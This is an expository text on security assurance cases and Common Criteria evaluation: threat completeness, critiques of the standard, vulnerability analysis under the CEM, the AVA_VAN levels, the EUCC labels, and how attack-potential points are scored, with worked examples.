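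It is better to search for threats from two directions. Engineers at Volvo Trucks begin with the vehicle's assets and use STRIDE to identify what could go wrong with them. They then work through a library of routes into a vehicle, including mobile and Bluetooth connections, diagnostic and USB ports, and less obvious routes such as interference by laser or ultrasound. If the second search finds a path to an asset that the first one missed, the engineers know that their first list of threats was incomplete.

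Two teams can estimate how many threats they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 20 threats, another lists 15, and 12 threats are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all the threats there are, the total is 15/0.6, or 25. The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different threats, so about two are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by catching and marking some, then seeing how many fish in the next catch are marked.

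The estimate is reliable only if the threats on one team's list are no easier for the other team to find than any other threats. This is unlikely, because security engineers read the same books and remember the same famous attacks. Both teams will list the well-known threats, so the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The overlap also can't be used to estimate how many attacks have yet to be invented, since those can't appear on either list.

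Experience with earlier systems has a similar limit. Goodenough and colleagues hope that organisations will share patterns, which are reusable outlines of arguments, and expect a widely used pattern to leave out less than a fresh case. They suggest that a good security record for systems built on a pattern could be evidence too. This is sensible for known attacks, but if a widely shared pattern has a gap, every system built on it may have the same gap, and an attacker who finds it once can look for it elsewhere. Penetration testers, who try to break in with the owner's permission, can disprove a completeness claim by finding something new. If they don't, the owner learns only that those testers found nothing new in the time they had.

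The claim that all threats have been identified is therefore the weakest part of most security cases, and it gets weaker with age. Goodenough and colleagues expect security cases to need revision more often than safety cases, because attackers adapt and can unexpectedly make an old assumption false. It would be more honest to state the date and method of the search, as in "On 1 March, two teams using these sources found no further threats," so that the owner can decide when to search again.

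### What the studies found

The best evidence that writing out an argument exposes mistakes comes from Graydon and Kelly, who treated the Common Criteria itself as an argument. The main claim they tested, which they put together from the standard's own security model, was that a product that passes evaluation "correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets". Graydon turned the standard's requirements and stated objectives into a diagram of claims and evidence, keeping the original wording where possible, and searched it for vague terms, hidden assumptions, fallacies and missing evidence. He found 173 problems. After checking each one against the standard, he dropped 52, mostly because he had introduced them himself in drawing the diagram. The remaining 121 included 60 about missing or inadequate evidence, 28 about poor explanations of what the evidence was for,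 and 33 others, mainly about vagueness.

Some of the problems are easy for an outsider to appreciate:

- From EAL4 upwards, the developer must supply source code detailed enough to build the product from. The standard did not require complete evidence that the developer had actually built the product from that code.
- The standard required tests of every subsystem, and at higher levels of every module, but set no minimum for how much of the code the tests must exercise. Standards for aircraft software do set one.
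- At EAL7 the developer must supply mathematical proofs, but the standard required no evidence that the software used to check them was reliable.
- One stated objective at the top two levels was "exhaustive" testing. The standard's own notes then explained that the required tests were not, strictly speaking, exhaustive.

A careless or dishonest developer could exploit the first of these flaws by showing evaluators clean source code and then shipping different code. Graydon and Kelly accept that experienced evaluators may apply the standard sensibly despite its flaws.

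The count of 121 is not a count of security holes in certified products. One analyst, who was not a security specialist, did the work over several weeks. He and Kelly had no objective way to measure how serious each problem was. They also left out the CEM, the companion document that tells evaluators how to apply the standard. At least one complaint, that the standard never defines "basic" or "high" attack potential, comes from this omission, because the CEM defines both. They examined the 2009 version, and ISO/IEC issued a fifth edition of the part on assurance requirements in May 2026, so some of the problems may be gone. Still, one outsider using a diagram found many problems that committees had missed through several revisions.

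T. Scott Ankrum and Alfred Kromholz had earlier drawn three standards as assurance cases: the Common Criteria, a standard for aircraft software and one for medical devices. According to Kaneko and colleagues, the two looked only at the assurance requirements of the Common Criteria, and found that the three cases had similar structures. Evaluators could therefore probably learn to read such cases across industries. The similarity does not show whether people find more weaknesses with these cases than with other methods.

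There is little research on that question. The literature review by Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato began with 8,440 search results. The papers it included describe many ways to build the argument but say much less about how to choose evidence or judge whether it is good enough. In one scheme, the writer scores each piece of evidence from −2 to 2 for how well it supports a claim, with no criteria for choosing the score. Most researchers tested their methods on examples they had made up. None reported a failed trial or argued against using security cases, though the reviewers recognise that this may reflect what gets published. The reviewers also found no studies that compared different approaches in different settings.

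The evaluation of CASCADE has some of the same weaknesses. Mohamad and colleagues discussed the method with industry experts while developing it, but held the final evaluation with one security expert at Volvo Trucks, which had helped create it. They found that its steps matched the company's existing work well, so engineers could reuse much of what they already produced. This matters because a method that ignores existing work is unlikely to last. But the evaluation did not test whether a CASCADE case would have revealed a weakness that the company's engineers had missed. The expert also wanted the case to be kept up to date throughout a vehicle's life, which CASCADE did not yet cover.

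Vehicle manufacturers have to write cybersecurity cases without waiting for better research, because ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity published in 2021, requires them. Mohamad, who worked from a draft of the standard, complained that it gave no specific guidance on how to create or use a case. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply while producing cases of very different depth.

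### Disclosure and paperwork

A frank security case would be useful to an attacker because it lists the assumptions that must hold, the attack paths the engineers considered and the risks they accepted. Mohamad and colleagues note that safety information is usually widely available, whereas companies treat their threat and risk analyses as sensitive. This secrecy may explain why researchers have so few real cases to study.

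Secrecy is a limited defence, because attackers with a good laboratory can do without the manufacturer's documents. Graydon and Kelly mention researchers who worked out a chip's secret design by shaving off one layer at a time and photographing each. Still, this work takes time and money, so publishing everything would help less capable attackers. A reasonable compromise is to write the case at different levels of detail. CASCADE allows for this, with requirements broken down as far as the code for developers and a coarser version for outsiders. The independent evaluator should see the full case, including known weaknesses. The buyer may not need to know exactly how an unrepaired weakness works, but does need to know every assumption that the buyer is supposed to make true, such as that the headlamp wiring is protected.

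The other worry is that people will write the case to satisfy a rule and learn nothing from it. This has happened in safety engineering. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe, and the work had become a paperwork exercise.

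Companies face similar temptations with security cases. Mohamad and colleagues asked ten security experts at a large vehicle manufacturer to rank possible uses for them. Three of the top five were proving compliance to the authorities, defending the company in court and checking that suppliers had met their contracts. For these uses, the company benefits from a case that looks complete. The other two were planning improvements to a product and deciding whether it was ready for release, which require a case that reveals problems. A single document is unlikely to serve both purposes well, especially if the company's lawyers have final approval.

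The Common Criteria also allows empty paperwork. A developer's security target must include a rationale for the chosen assurance requirements, but Graydon and Kelly found that the CEM accepted any explanation that did not obviously contradict the rest of the document. The developer therefore has little reason to think about the rationale. CESG, then the British government's technical authority for information security, warned in a 2011 presentation that an assurance case "should not become a tick-box exercise". It still thought the method worth trying, partly because a written argument would help new evaluators understand why their predecessors had approved a product.

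Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter and having the people who work with the equipment produce them, rather than outside contractors. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for dangers. Security cases would benefit from the same change of purpose. A company could ask reviewers to find the claim they would attack first, and require the authors to respond with better evidence, a change to the product or a narrower claim. If the first few reviews change nothing, the company should question whether the reviewers were critical enough before concluding that the case is sound.

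## How evaluators search for vulnerabilities under the Common Criteria

Evaluators in a Common Criteria laboratory question the developer's argument and attack a working copy of the product. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022) sets out the procedure.

Suppose a company wants an EAL4 certificate for a program that lets hospital staff look up patient records on a web page after logging in with a password. At this level the program must resist attackers with enhanced-basic potential, the second-weakest of the standard's four attacker strengths. The evaluators first check that their copy matches the version and configuration in the security target. If they are unsure of its state, they reinstall it using only the instructions customers receive.

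### Building a list of suspected weaknesses

By this point the evaluators have read the design documents and user guidance for other parts of the evaluation. While reading, they noted areas of concern, which are parts of the product, such as a needlessly complicated interface, that meet the requirements but may hide a mistake. An area of concern becomes a potential vulnerability once the evaluators know of a way to attack it or a published flaw that may apply.

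They then search public sources. A guide from IPA, the Japanese agency that runs the national certification scheme, based on the previous edition of the CEM, advises evaluators to look for known flaws in the type of product, in competing products and in any components the developer has reused. For example, if the hospital program uses OpenSSL, a common encryption library, they should look up OpenSSL's flaws. If they find a flaw in a competitor's product, they should suspect that the hospital program has it as well. IPA also warns against relying on one or two vulnerability databases, because other sources may have information that is just as easy to find.

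Public sources are unlikely to reveal a mistake that only this program contains, so the evaluators also study the documents and guess where mistakes might be, a technique called flaw hypothesis. IPA suggests listing every security function and every interface, even those that seem unrelated to security, and asking how an attacker might exploit each one. If the design includes a countermeasure, the evaluators check that somebody has tested it and then look for ways to defeat it. For example, encryption should stop an eavesdropper on the hospital network from reading passwords, so they would then ask whether an attacker could switch the encryption off or steal the key.

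Evaluators exclude suspected weaknesses that nobody could exploit in the product's operating environment. For example, they may exclude an attack that requires opening the server if the security target lists a locked server room as an assumption. They record their reasons for each exclusion, then rank the remaining weaknesses by how likely each is to exist, how much effort an attacker would need and how much control the attacker would gain.

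### Five kinds of attack

The CEM gives evaluators five general headings to help them think of attacks, and the national certification body may add weaknesses typical of the type of product. IPA illustrates the headings using a password login as an example.

| Heading | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | The attacker avoids the protection | The attacker types the address of an inner page and reaches it without logging in |
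| Tampering | The attacker alters or disables the protection | The attacker overwrites the file that stores the passwords |
| Direct attack | The attacker tries to overcome the protection itself | The attacker tries one password after another |
| Monitoring | The attacker learns secrets by observing the product at work | The attacker intercepts passwords as they cross the network |
| Misuse | The product's own users run it insecurely without realising | Poor instructions leave staff unaware that the limit on password attempts is off |

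Bypassing can depend on timing. In one Common Criteria example, a user with access to highly sensitive data starts a background program that reads the data and sends it to the user's screen. The user then logs out and logs in again with fewer rights. If the background program is still running, the data keeps arriving, even though every access check was correct when the product made it.

Tampering includes physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply or shining light on its circuits to cause errors. It also includes pushing the product beyond its limits. For example, an attacker might fill the log that records suspicious events, so evaluators check what the product does when the log is full.

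Evaluators can often assess a direct attack by calculation instead of carrying it out. Suppose the hospital login also asks for a random six-digit code that stays the same, and accepts five guesses a minute. An attacker would need 500,000 guesses on average, which would take about 69 days. The evaluators must still confirm for themselves that the program enforces the limit. If users choose their own passwords or codes, the evaluators should assume the worst case, such as a code like 123456.

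Monitoring includes observing side channels, which are physical traces of what a product is doing. The time a chip takes to do a calculation, or the power it uses, may reveal part of a secret key. An attacker can sometimes measure timing over a network, but has to be near the device to measure its power use.

Misuse has a narrower meaning here than usual and covers instructions that are incomplete or too burdensome to follow, and settings that leave the product insecure without warning. Evaluators can look for these problems by comparing the user guidance with the specification. For example, if the hospital program has a maintenance mode that the manual does not mention, an administrator may leave it on.

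### The tests and the verdict

Before testing, the evaluators write a plan detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat the tests and get an equivalent result. Suppose they suspect that staff can open some pages of the hospital program without logging in. Their plan might read:

1. Set up the server as the security target describes, with one nurse's account and one invented patient.
2. Log in as the nurse, open each type of page and copy its address.
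3. Log out, and enter each address in a browser on another computer.
4. Expect the program to refuse every request. Record any page that opens.
5. Delete the account and the patient.

Evaluators may add tests as they go, as long as they record them. If a suspected weakness turns out not to exist, they should find out whether they misunderstood the design or the developer's documents were wrong.

In this example, the program refuses every request except those for scanned letters, which open for anyone who has the address. An attacker on the hospital network could read them with an ordinary browser. The program fails even though the other pages all passed, because one successful attack within the assumed strength is enough. The national scheme decides whether the developer can repair the program and continue or has to submit it again.

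The evaluators also find an error in the code that reads scanned letters, but they estimate that an expert would need about three months to turn it into a working attack. That much effort is beyond an enhanced-basic attacker, so they list the error as a residual vulnerability, which does not affect the verdict. They must report the source of each exploitable or residual vulnerability, the security requirement it violates, and the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need.

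The same vulnerability can therefore lead to different verdicts at different levels. In one of IPA's examples, an expert needs up to two weeks to adapt an attack tool from the internet. A product with this weakness passes at EAL1 to EAL3 but fails at EAL4. If somebody has published a tool that works without changes, the product fails at all four levels. Attackers may also be able to exploit one weakness in several ways. A beginner might guess a password slowly, while a more skilled attacker does it quickly with many computers. Evaluators have to rate every attack path they can think of, and the product must withstand them all.

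The verdict depends partly on estimates. At AVA_VAN.2 and AVA_VAN.3, two of the five levels of vulnerability analysis, evaluators may leave a suspected weakness untested if their analysis indicates that only a stronger attacker could exploit it. This saves time, but if they overestimate the difficulty, the product can pass with a serious weakness that nobody tried to exploit. When a test succeeds, IPA tells evaluators to recalculate the rating from the effort the attack actually took, but they cannot correct their estimates for untested attacks this way.

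As with any penetration test, the value of a clean result depends on what the evaluators knew, where they looked and how long they spent. The hospital program might have passed with the same flaw if nobody on the team had thought to open pages without logging in. The Common Criteria standard states that whether evaluators notice weaknesses during other work depends on their knowledge and experience. Evaluators therefore have to report how they tested, which configurations they used and how deeply they looked, so that the national body can judge the search as well as its result.

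### What changes from level to level

The five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, differ in what the evaluators read, how they organise the search and how strong an attacker they imitate. The Common Criteria assigns one of these levels to each EAL. The last column gives the corresponding level in the EU's certification scheme, the EUCC.

| Level | What the evaluators read | How they search | Attacker the product must resist | EAL | EUCC level |
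|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Security target, user guidance and public sources | Search of public sources | Basic | EAL1 | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the interface specification, design and security architecture | Unstructured | Basic | EAL2 and EAL3 | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also selected source code or its hardware equivalent | Focused | Enhanced-basic | EAL4 | High |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Also the rest of the source code or hardware equivalent supplied | Methodical | Moderate | EAL5 | High |
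| AVA_VAN.5 | The same material as at AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical | High | EAL6 and EAL7 | High |

At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators look only for weaknesses that are easy to identify. AVA_VAN.2 assumes an attacker of the same strength, but evaluators can now find design mistakes that nobody has published. This search is unstructured, which means it has no fixed plan. Evaluators use the five headings and their experience of similar products.

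In a focused search, evaluators follow up the areas of concern and look at a representative sample of the documents. What they read can depend on what an attacker could get. If the developer keeps the source code secret, the evaluators may use it only to investigate particular concerns. If the code is public, they should include it in the search and assume that attackers will study it. From this level upwards, evaluators are also expected to know about attacks described in conference papers and university theses.

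In a methodical search, the evaluators state in advance what they will read, how they will examine it and what kinds of hypothesis they will form, and they agree this plan with the national body. They can no longer rely on a sample and must show that their method covers all the material. For the hospital program, they might plan to check how every interface handles badly formed input. They are then less likely to overlook part of the product, but they can still miss an attack if they don't know the technique behind it.

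AVA_VAN.5 adds no new material and uses the same kind of search as AVA_VAN.4. The evaluators imitate a stronger attacker, so a product now fails because of some vulnerabilities that they could list as residual at AVA_VAN.4. A product can still have residual vulnerabilities if exploiting them would take more than high attack potential.

Evaluators usually have more information about a product than an attacker would, which partly makes up for having less time. ISO/IEC describe the evaluator as simulating an attacker "in a limited timeframe". An outsider might take months to work out a design that evaluators can read in a day. When evaluators rate an attack, they have to include the effort a real attacker would need to get the same knowledge.

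### "Substantial" and "high" in Europe

The EUCC classifies certificates by their AVA_VAN level. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) counts AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 as "substantial" and AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5 as "high". An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), left this division unchanged.

The word "high" can mislead buyers. In the Common Criteria, high attack potential describes the strongest class of attackers, and a product has to resist them only if it is evaluated at AVA_VAN.5. Under the EUCC, the hospital program could receive a "high" certificate for resisting enhanced-basic attackers, who are two classes weaker. The scheme's label also has to show the AVA_VAN level, which buyers worried about skilled attackers should check first.

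The European Commission normally allows the top two levels, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, only for products that have an agreed evaluation method. These are mainly smartcards and similar devices, and hardware inside a protective casing, such as payment terminals. For any other product, the laboratory needs either a listed protection profile or special approval from the national authority, which must also approve the method. The restriction makes sense because a claim to resist very capable attackers means little if the laboratory does not know how such attackers work.

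The EUCC also forbids developers to assess their own products. Laboratories that work at the "high" level must show they can test resistance to skilled attackers, and the bodies that issue "high" certificates undergo peer assessment.

The European Commission treats repairing an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, so the repaired product needs another evaluation. An unchanged product may also need reassessment if the threats to it change. If the product does badly in the reassessment, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. The amendment also requires the EU's cybersecurity agency to publish the security target for every certificate, so buyers can check which threats and assumptions the evaluators worked from.

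### What the search leaves out

Evaluators do not have to look for attacks stronger than the evaluation assumes, so a short list of residual vulnerabilities may mean either that the product has few or that nobody looked for them.

The search also excludes the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, as it did for the laptop program. The evaluators do check whether the random numbers used to generate the hospital program's keys are unpredictable enough, and other parts of the evaluation cover whether the developer has implemented the algorithms correctly.

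The security target also rules some attacks out of consideration. IPA explains that a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it undermines a security function listed in the security target. If the developer of the hospital program has promised only to keep records confidential, the program can pass even though anyone on the network can crash it, which could stop doctors from seeing records in an emergency.

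### Open search or prescribed checks

The evaluation described so far is attack-based, because evaluators decide what to test after studying the product. The 2022 edition of the standard also supports specification-based evaluation, in which a protection profile and its supporting documents prescribe the tests in advance. According to ISO/IEC, evaluators then use only these tests and do not devise penetration tests for the individual product. The results should leave no room for interpretation.

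These evaluations often have no EAL. They use exact conformance, which means the developer must take all the requirements from the profile and cannot add others. According to atsec's *understanding policy letter 12 core functionality*, the US scheme, NIAP, requires exact conformance with profiles it has approved. The profiles must cover the product's main purpose, and NIAP may ask why a product with wireless networking does not claim the wireless requirements. NIAP was also technical editor of the *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), which contained rules for exact conformance before the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria included them.

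The main argument for prescribed checks is consistency. Under an open search, one laboratory might notice the unprotected letters in the hospital program while another missed the same flaw in a rival's program. The rival would get a certificate because its laboratory was less thorough. With prescribed checks, both products undergo the same tests, and buyers can see what those tests were. Developers can also run the tests before paying for an evaluation. ND iTC, the international technical community for network devices, publishes mandatory checks for products that follow its profile, to produce "comparable, transparent and repeatable results".

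An open search can go deeper because the evaluators can respond to what they find. They can choose tests to suit the programming language, since C programs tend to have different weaknesses from Python programs, and they can use recently published attacks. ISO/IEC acknowledge that prescribed checks may miss relevant new attacks that the profile's writers did not consider. If the profile for hospital programs listed tests for the login page and the patient records but not for scanned letters, the program would pass despite its flaw. A developer could also fix only what is on the list.

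Prescribed checks are sensible for ordinary products whose attackers mostly reuse known methods, because they ensure every laboratory looks for the same common mistakes. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a product can resist attackers who invent new methods, so a product that has to face such attackers needs evaluators who are free to try attacks that are not on the list.

A laboratory can use both shared attack methods and tests its evaluators devise themselves. ISO and IEC allow dedicated methods in attack-based evaluation where a technology is mature, and the European Commission expects laboratories that test payment terminals and similar hardware to be able to carry out a documented set of attacks. The shared methods make a laboratory less likely to overlook a familiar attack, and evaluators can add tests when they see something suspicious in a particular terminal.

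## How an attack-potential rating is calculated

When an attack on a product succeeds, the evaluators decide whether the attack was easy enough that the product should fail. They score the effort on five factors, add up the points and compare the total with the level the developer claimed. The points come from an annex to Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), and evaluators use them unless their national scheme requires a different method.

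### The five factors

Elapsed time covers the whole attack, from suspecting a weakness to working out a method and carrying it out. Evaluators assume a fast attacker, because that is the worst case for the product's owner.

| Time needed, up to | 1 day | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

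Expertise is skill that an attacker could use on many products, such as experience with internet protocols. Knowledge of the product is information specific to it, such as its design documents. Window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs, measured in time or in copies of the product, since a physical attack on a chip may destroy it. The last factor is equipment, which includes software.

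| Factor | Level | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman | No particular expertise | 0 |
| | Proficient | Familiar with how this type of product handles security | 3 |
| | Expert | Knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and how to devise new attacks | 6 |
| | Multiple experts | Different steps need experts from quite different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation | 8 |
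| Knowledge of the product | Public | Anyone can find it, for example on the internet | 0 |
| | Restricted | The developer shares it with other organisations under a confidentiality agreement | 3 |
| | Sensitive | Only certain teams inside the developer's company can see it | 7 |
| | Critical | Only a few individuals know it, under very tight control | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited | The attacker runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough copies | 0 |
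| | Easy | Less than a day of access and fewer than 10 copies | 1 |
| | Moderate | Less than a month of access and fewer than 100 copies | 4 |
| | Difficult | At least a month of access, or at least 100 copies | 10 |
| | None | The attacker cannot get enough access or enough copies | No score: the attack is not possible |
| Equipment | Standard | Readily available, such as a free download or a simple script | 0 |
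| | Specialised | Obtainable without undue effort, such as power-analysis tools or hundreds of PCs linked over the internet | 4 |
| | Bespoke | Specially made, tightly controlled or very expensive | 7 |
| | Multiple bespoke | Different steps need different bespoke equipment | 9 |

If an attack needs several kinds of knowledge, only the highest level counts. Three proficient people working together still count as proficient. But two clearly different sets of specialised equipment move up a level and count as bespoke. Evaluators can choose a value between two levels when an attack falls near a boundary. For example, an attack that uses up 20 copies of a product might score 2 or 3 for window of opportunity.

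### From points to a verdict

The total falls into one of five bands, which determine the levels of vulnerability analysis the product can still pass.

| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.4 |
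| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

The rating names are easy to misread because they describe the attacker who can carry out the attack, not the one the product resists. If the easiest attack on a product scores 21, an attacker with high potential can carry it out, so the product resists only attackers up to moderate potential. It would fail an evaluation at AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to attackers with high potential.

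A product's resistance is the lowest score among all successful attack paths, because a single successful attack can make the product fail the evaluation. This score must be at least 10 for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5.

Suppose anyone can download a product's file of encrypted passwords, and one ordinary PC would take 150 days to try every likely password. If a layman leaves the PC running, the attack scores 15 for time and 0 for the other factors, which puts it in the Moderate band. A proficient attacker with 200 linked PCs could finish in 18 hours. That attack scores 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment, or 7 in total. Because the lowest-scoring attack determines the result, the product fails at every level.

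The evaluators may not have found the easiest attack path, so their result is an upper limit on the product's resistance. Finding another path can lower that limit but not raise it.

Developers also use these tables when they write a security target. They score each attacker the product has to withstand, take the highest score and choose a level that covers it. If the strongest attacker has moderate potential, the developer can choose AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

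### An attack worth 18 points

Suppose a company makes a controller that unlocks office doors when somebody presents a valid pass, and an expert wants to extract its secret key. The expert gets hold of the installation manual, which the company gives only to installers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Using the manual, the expert connects a power-analysis tool to a controller for one afternoon and works out the key from the recordings. The whole attack takes three weeks.

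| Factor | In this attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted manual | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | One afternoon with one controller (easy) | 1 |
| Equipment | Power-analysis tool (specialised) | 4 |
| Total | | 18 |

A total of 18 is in the Moderate band. If nobody finds a cheaper attack, the controller can meet AVA_VAN.3 but fails AVA_VAN.4.

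The score can drop without any change to the controller. If the manual leaks onto the internet, the total falls to 15, which is still Moderate. If somebody then publishes a program that analyses the recordings, a proficient person might need only a week. The attack would then score 1 for time, 3 for expertise, 1 for access and 4 for equipment, for a total of 9, and the controller would fail at every level.

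This is also why IPA's two attack-tool examples received different verdicts. The attack using a tool that an expert had to adapt scores 12 (2 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment). The attack using a ready-made tool scores only 3, all for expertise.

The hospital program could pass at AVA_VAN.3 despite its error in reading scanned letters, because three months of an expert's work scores at least 16 points in the tables, 10 for time and 6 for expertise. At AVA_VAN.4, the program would fail if the total were below 20.

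### The CEM's own example

Common Criteria works through an attack on a system that people log into from shared terminals with a PIN. Users choose their own PINs of four to six digits, without repeated digits or runs such as 7654. Nobody controls who uses the terminals or for how long. The calculation takes the weakest case, a four-digit PIN:

1. Without repeated digits there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible PINs.
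2. Seven of these are rising runs and seven are falling runs, which leaves 5,026.
3. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong PIN, but the count of wrong PINs resets after five minutes. An attacker can avoid the lock by entering five PINs every five minutes, or 60 an hour.
4. On average the attacker has to try half of the PINs, or 2,513, which takes about 42 hours.

In the example, a layman with easy access could succeed within days, using standard equipment and knowing nothing about the product. The total is 1, which is below Basic, so the attack potential is "not rated".

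Both the total and the label seem inconsistent with the tables. An attack of 42 hours scores 1 for time and easy access scores 1, for a total of 2. Strictly, easy access means less than a day, so 42 hours at a terminal should count as moderate access, which would bring the total to 5. A total of 1 would be right if access were unlimited, which would suit terminals that nobody controls, but the example calls the access easy. The label is harder to explain, because the Basic band starts at 0, the lowest possible total.

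Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) has four entries on this annex, which correct cross-references but leave the PIN example and the two tables unchanged. The discrepancy does not affect the verdict, since the system fails at every level whether the total is 1, 2 or 5. But it makes the example a poor guide for a new evaluator checking their own arithmetic.

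### Where the points come from

The idea of grading how hard a protection is to defeat is older than the Common Criteria. The European *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991) already included "strength of mechanisms" among the things to assess. The first version of the CEM followed in 1999.

The 2005 edition used a more complicated scale (Common Criteria, 2005). Evaluators scored each of the five factors twice, once for identifying a weakness and once for exploiting it, and added up the ten values. The two scores can differ greatly. An expert may need months to discover a flaw that anyone can then exploit with a published script, while a well-known flaw may take great effort to exploit every time. By 2009, evaluators were scoring each factor once for both phases combined, although the method for smartcards still separates them (GlobalPlatform, 2026).

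The older scale probably explains the odd label in the PIN example. In 2005, the lowest rating began at 10, and totals below that received "no rating". The same PIN system scored 11 on that scale, 5 for the days it took to guess the PIN and 6 for the days of access, so it resisted an attacker with low potential. On the current scale it resists no attacker, although the PINs, the lock and the 42 hours are the same, so scores from different editions are not comparable.

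The definitions have changed along with technology. In 2005 a protocol analyser, which records and decodes network traffic, counted as specialised equipment, and hundreds of PCs linked over the internet counted as bespoke. In the 2022 edition the analyser is standard and the PCs are specialised. Under the 2005 definitions, attacks with these tools would now be rated harder than they are.

According to Common Criteria, the 2005 points were meant to produce ratings consistent with the evaluation levels. They do not come from measurements of how long real attacks took. The 2022 edition describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for particular technologies and environments. If the scale works as intended, an attack worth 18 points is harder than one worth 9, but there is no reason to think it is twice as hard.

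### Adding factors that can replace one another

When evaluators add the points, they treat each factor as making an attack harder by a fixed amount, regardless of the others. But attackers can often trade one factor for another, as the proficient attacker did by using 200 PCs to save five months. Common Criteria recognises this and tells evaluators to use the less expensive combination.

The table still lets one factor substitute for another at a fixed rate. Moving from proficient to expert adds 3 points, as does extending an attack from one month to two. This may be about right for some attacks, because an expert could finish in one month what takes a proficient person two. But it makes little sense for attacks such as reading a key from inside a chip, where an extra month doesn't help a layman.

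Another weakness of the scale is that time adds at most 19 points, whether an attack takes seven months or 700 years. If a layman with a free program and unlimited access needed 700 years to guess a key, the attack would score 19. On points alone, the product would fail AVA_VAN.4 because of an attack that nobody could finish. Evaluators can avoid this result if the key expires first, because the window of opportunity is then "none". They may also justify a different rating for factors that the basic model leaves out.

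Luck is one of those factors. Suppose a bank card has one of 5,026 possible PINs and blocks itself after three wrong guesses. A thief who steals one card has about a 1 in 1,675 chance of guessing its PIN. The guesses take a minute and require no skill, so the attack would score almost nothing even though it nearly always fails. A gang would need to steal about 1,675 cards to expect one success. Needing at least 100 copies scores 10 for window of opportunity, which seems to reflect the difficulty better.

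Weaknesses can also make one another easier to exploit. Say the door controller has a service port that reveals half of its secret key. The other half is far too long to guess, so an attacker can't open the door using the port alone. But an attacker who uses the port needs power analysis only for the other half. If this cuts the work from three weeks for an expert to three days for a proficient person, the attack scores 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 12 and the controller fails AVA_VAN.3. Common Criteria warns that a combination of weaknesses may deserve a lower rating than any of them alone.

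The warning is hard to follow because ten suspected weaknesses have 1,023 possible combinations, including each weakness on its own, and no laboratory will work through them all. Evaluators have to pick the combinations that seem promising, so the result again depends on which attacks they think of.

### Why motivation gets no points

Common Criteria describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no points for motivation. The word can refer to several things, none of which gives evaluators a usable number:

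- How likely an attack is. A highly motivated enemy suggests that an attack is coming, and an unmotivated one that it is not, but between these extremes it is hard to derive a probability.
- How valuable the asset is. Valuable assets attract attackers, but value is subjective and depends largely on the owner's view.
- How much an attacker is willing to spend. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire the skill and equipment needed, while a capable one with little interest may not bother.

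Leaving motivation out seems right, because the points are supposed to measure how much effort an attack takes. A safe takes the same effort to open whether it contains cash or old receipts. Motivation affects who will make that effort, a question Littlewood and colleagues also set aside when they tried to measure security by effort.

Motivation still matters when someone chooses the level at which a product should be evaluated. If a hospital expects journalists to pay for a celebrity's medical records, it should assume that attackers will hire experts and buy equipment, so it should look for a product evaluated at a higher level. Common Criteria allows the writer of a protection profile to include motivation explicitly, since the writer may know the environment well enough to quantify the motivation.

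### Would two evaluators agree?

According to IPA, the Common Criteria method is designed so that evaluators at accredited laboratories reach the same results. The scoring still leaves plenty of room for them to differ, because the Enhanced-Basic band is only four points wide and choosing the next level up for expertise or knowledge usually adds three or four points.

In the door-controller example, one evaluator classed the installation manual as restricted. Another might class the information as sensitive, arguing that the crucial page describes a design detail that only one of the company's teams is supposed to see. That would raise the score from 18 to 22, and the controller would pass AVA_VAN.4. The two evaluators would reach opposite verdicts even though they agree on what the attacker did, how long it took and which tool it needed.

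Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro needed a set of vulnerabilities with reliable ratings for their 2026 paper, *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*. They used only ones found by a single evaluator at the laboratory of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, because different evaluators might interpret the factors differently. They also cite a 2011 article by Zhou and Ramacciotti that criticised the CEM's vulnerability analysis as too generic, abstract and subjective, and they call for a user guide to make ratings more consistent.

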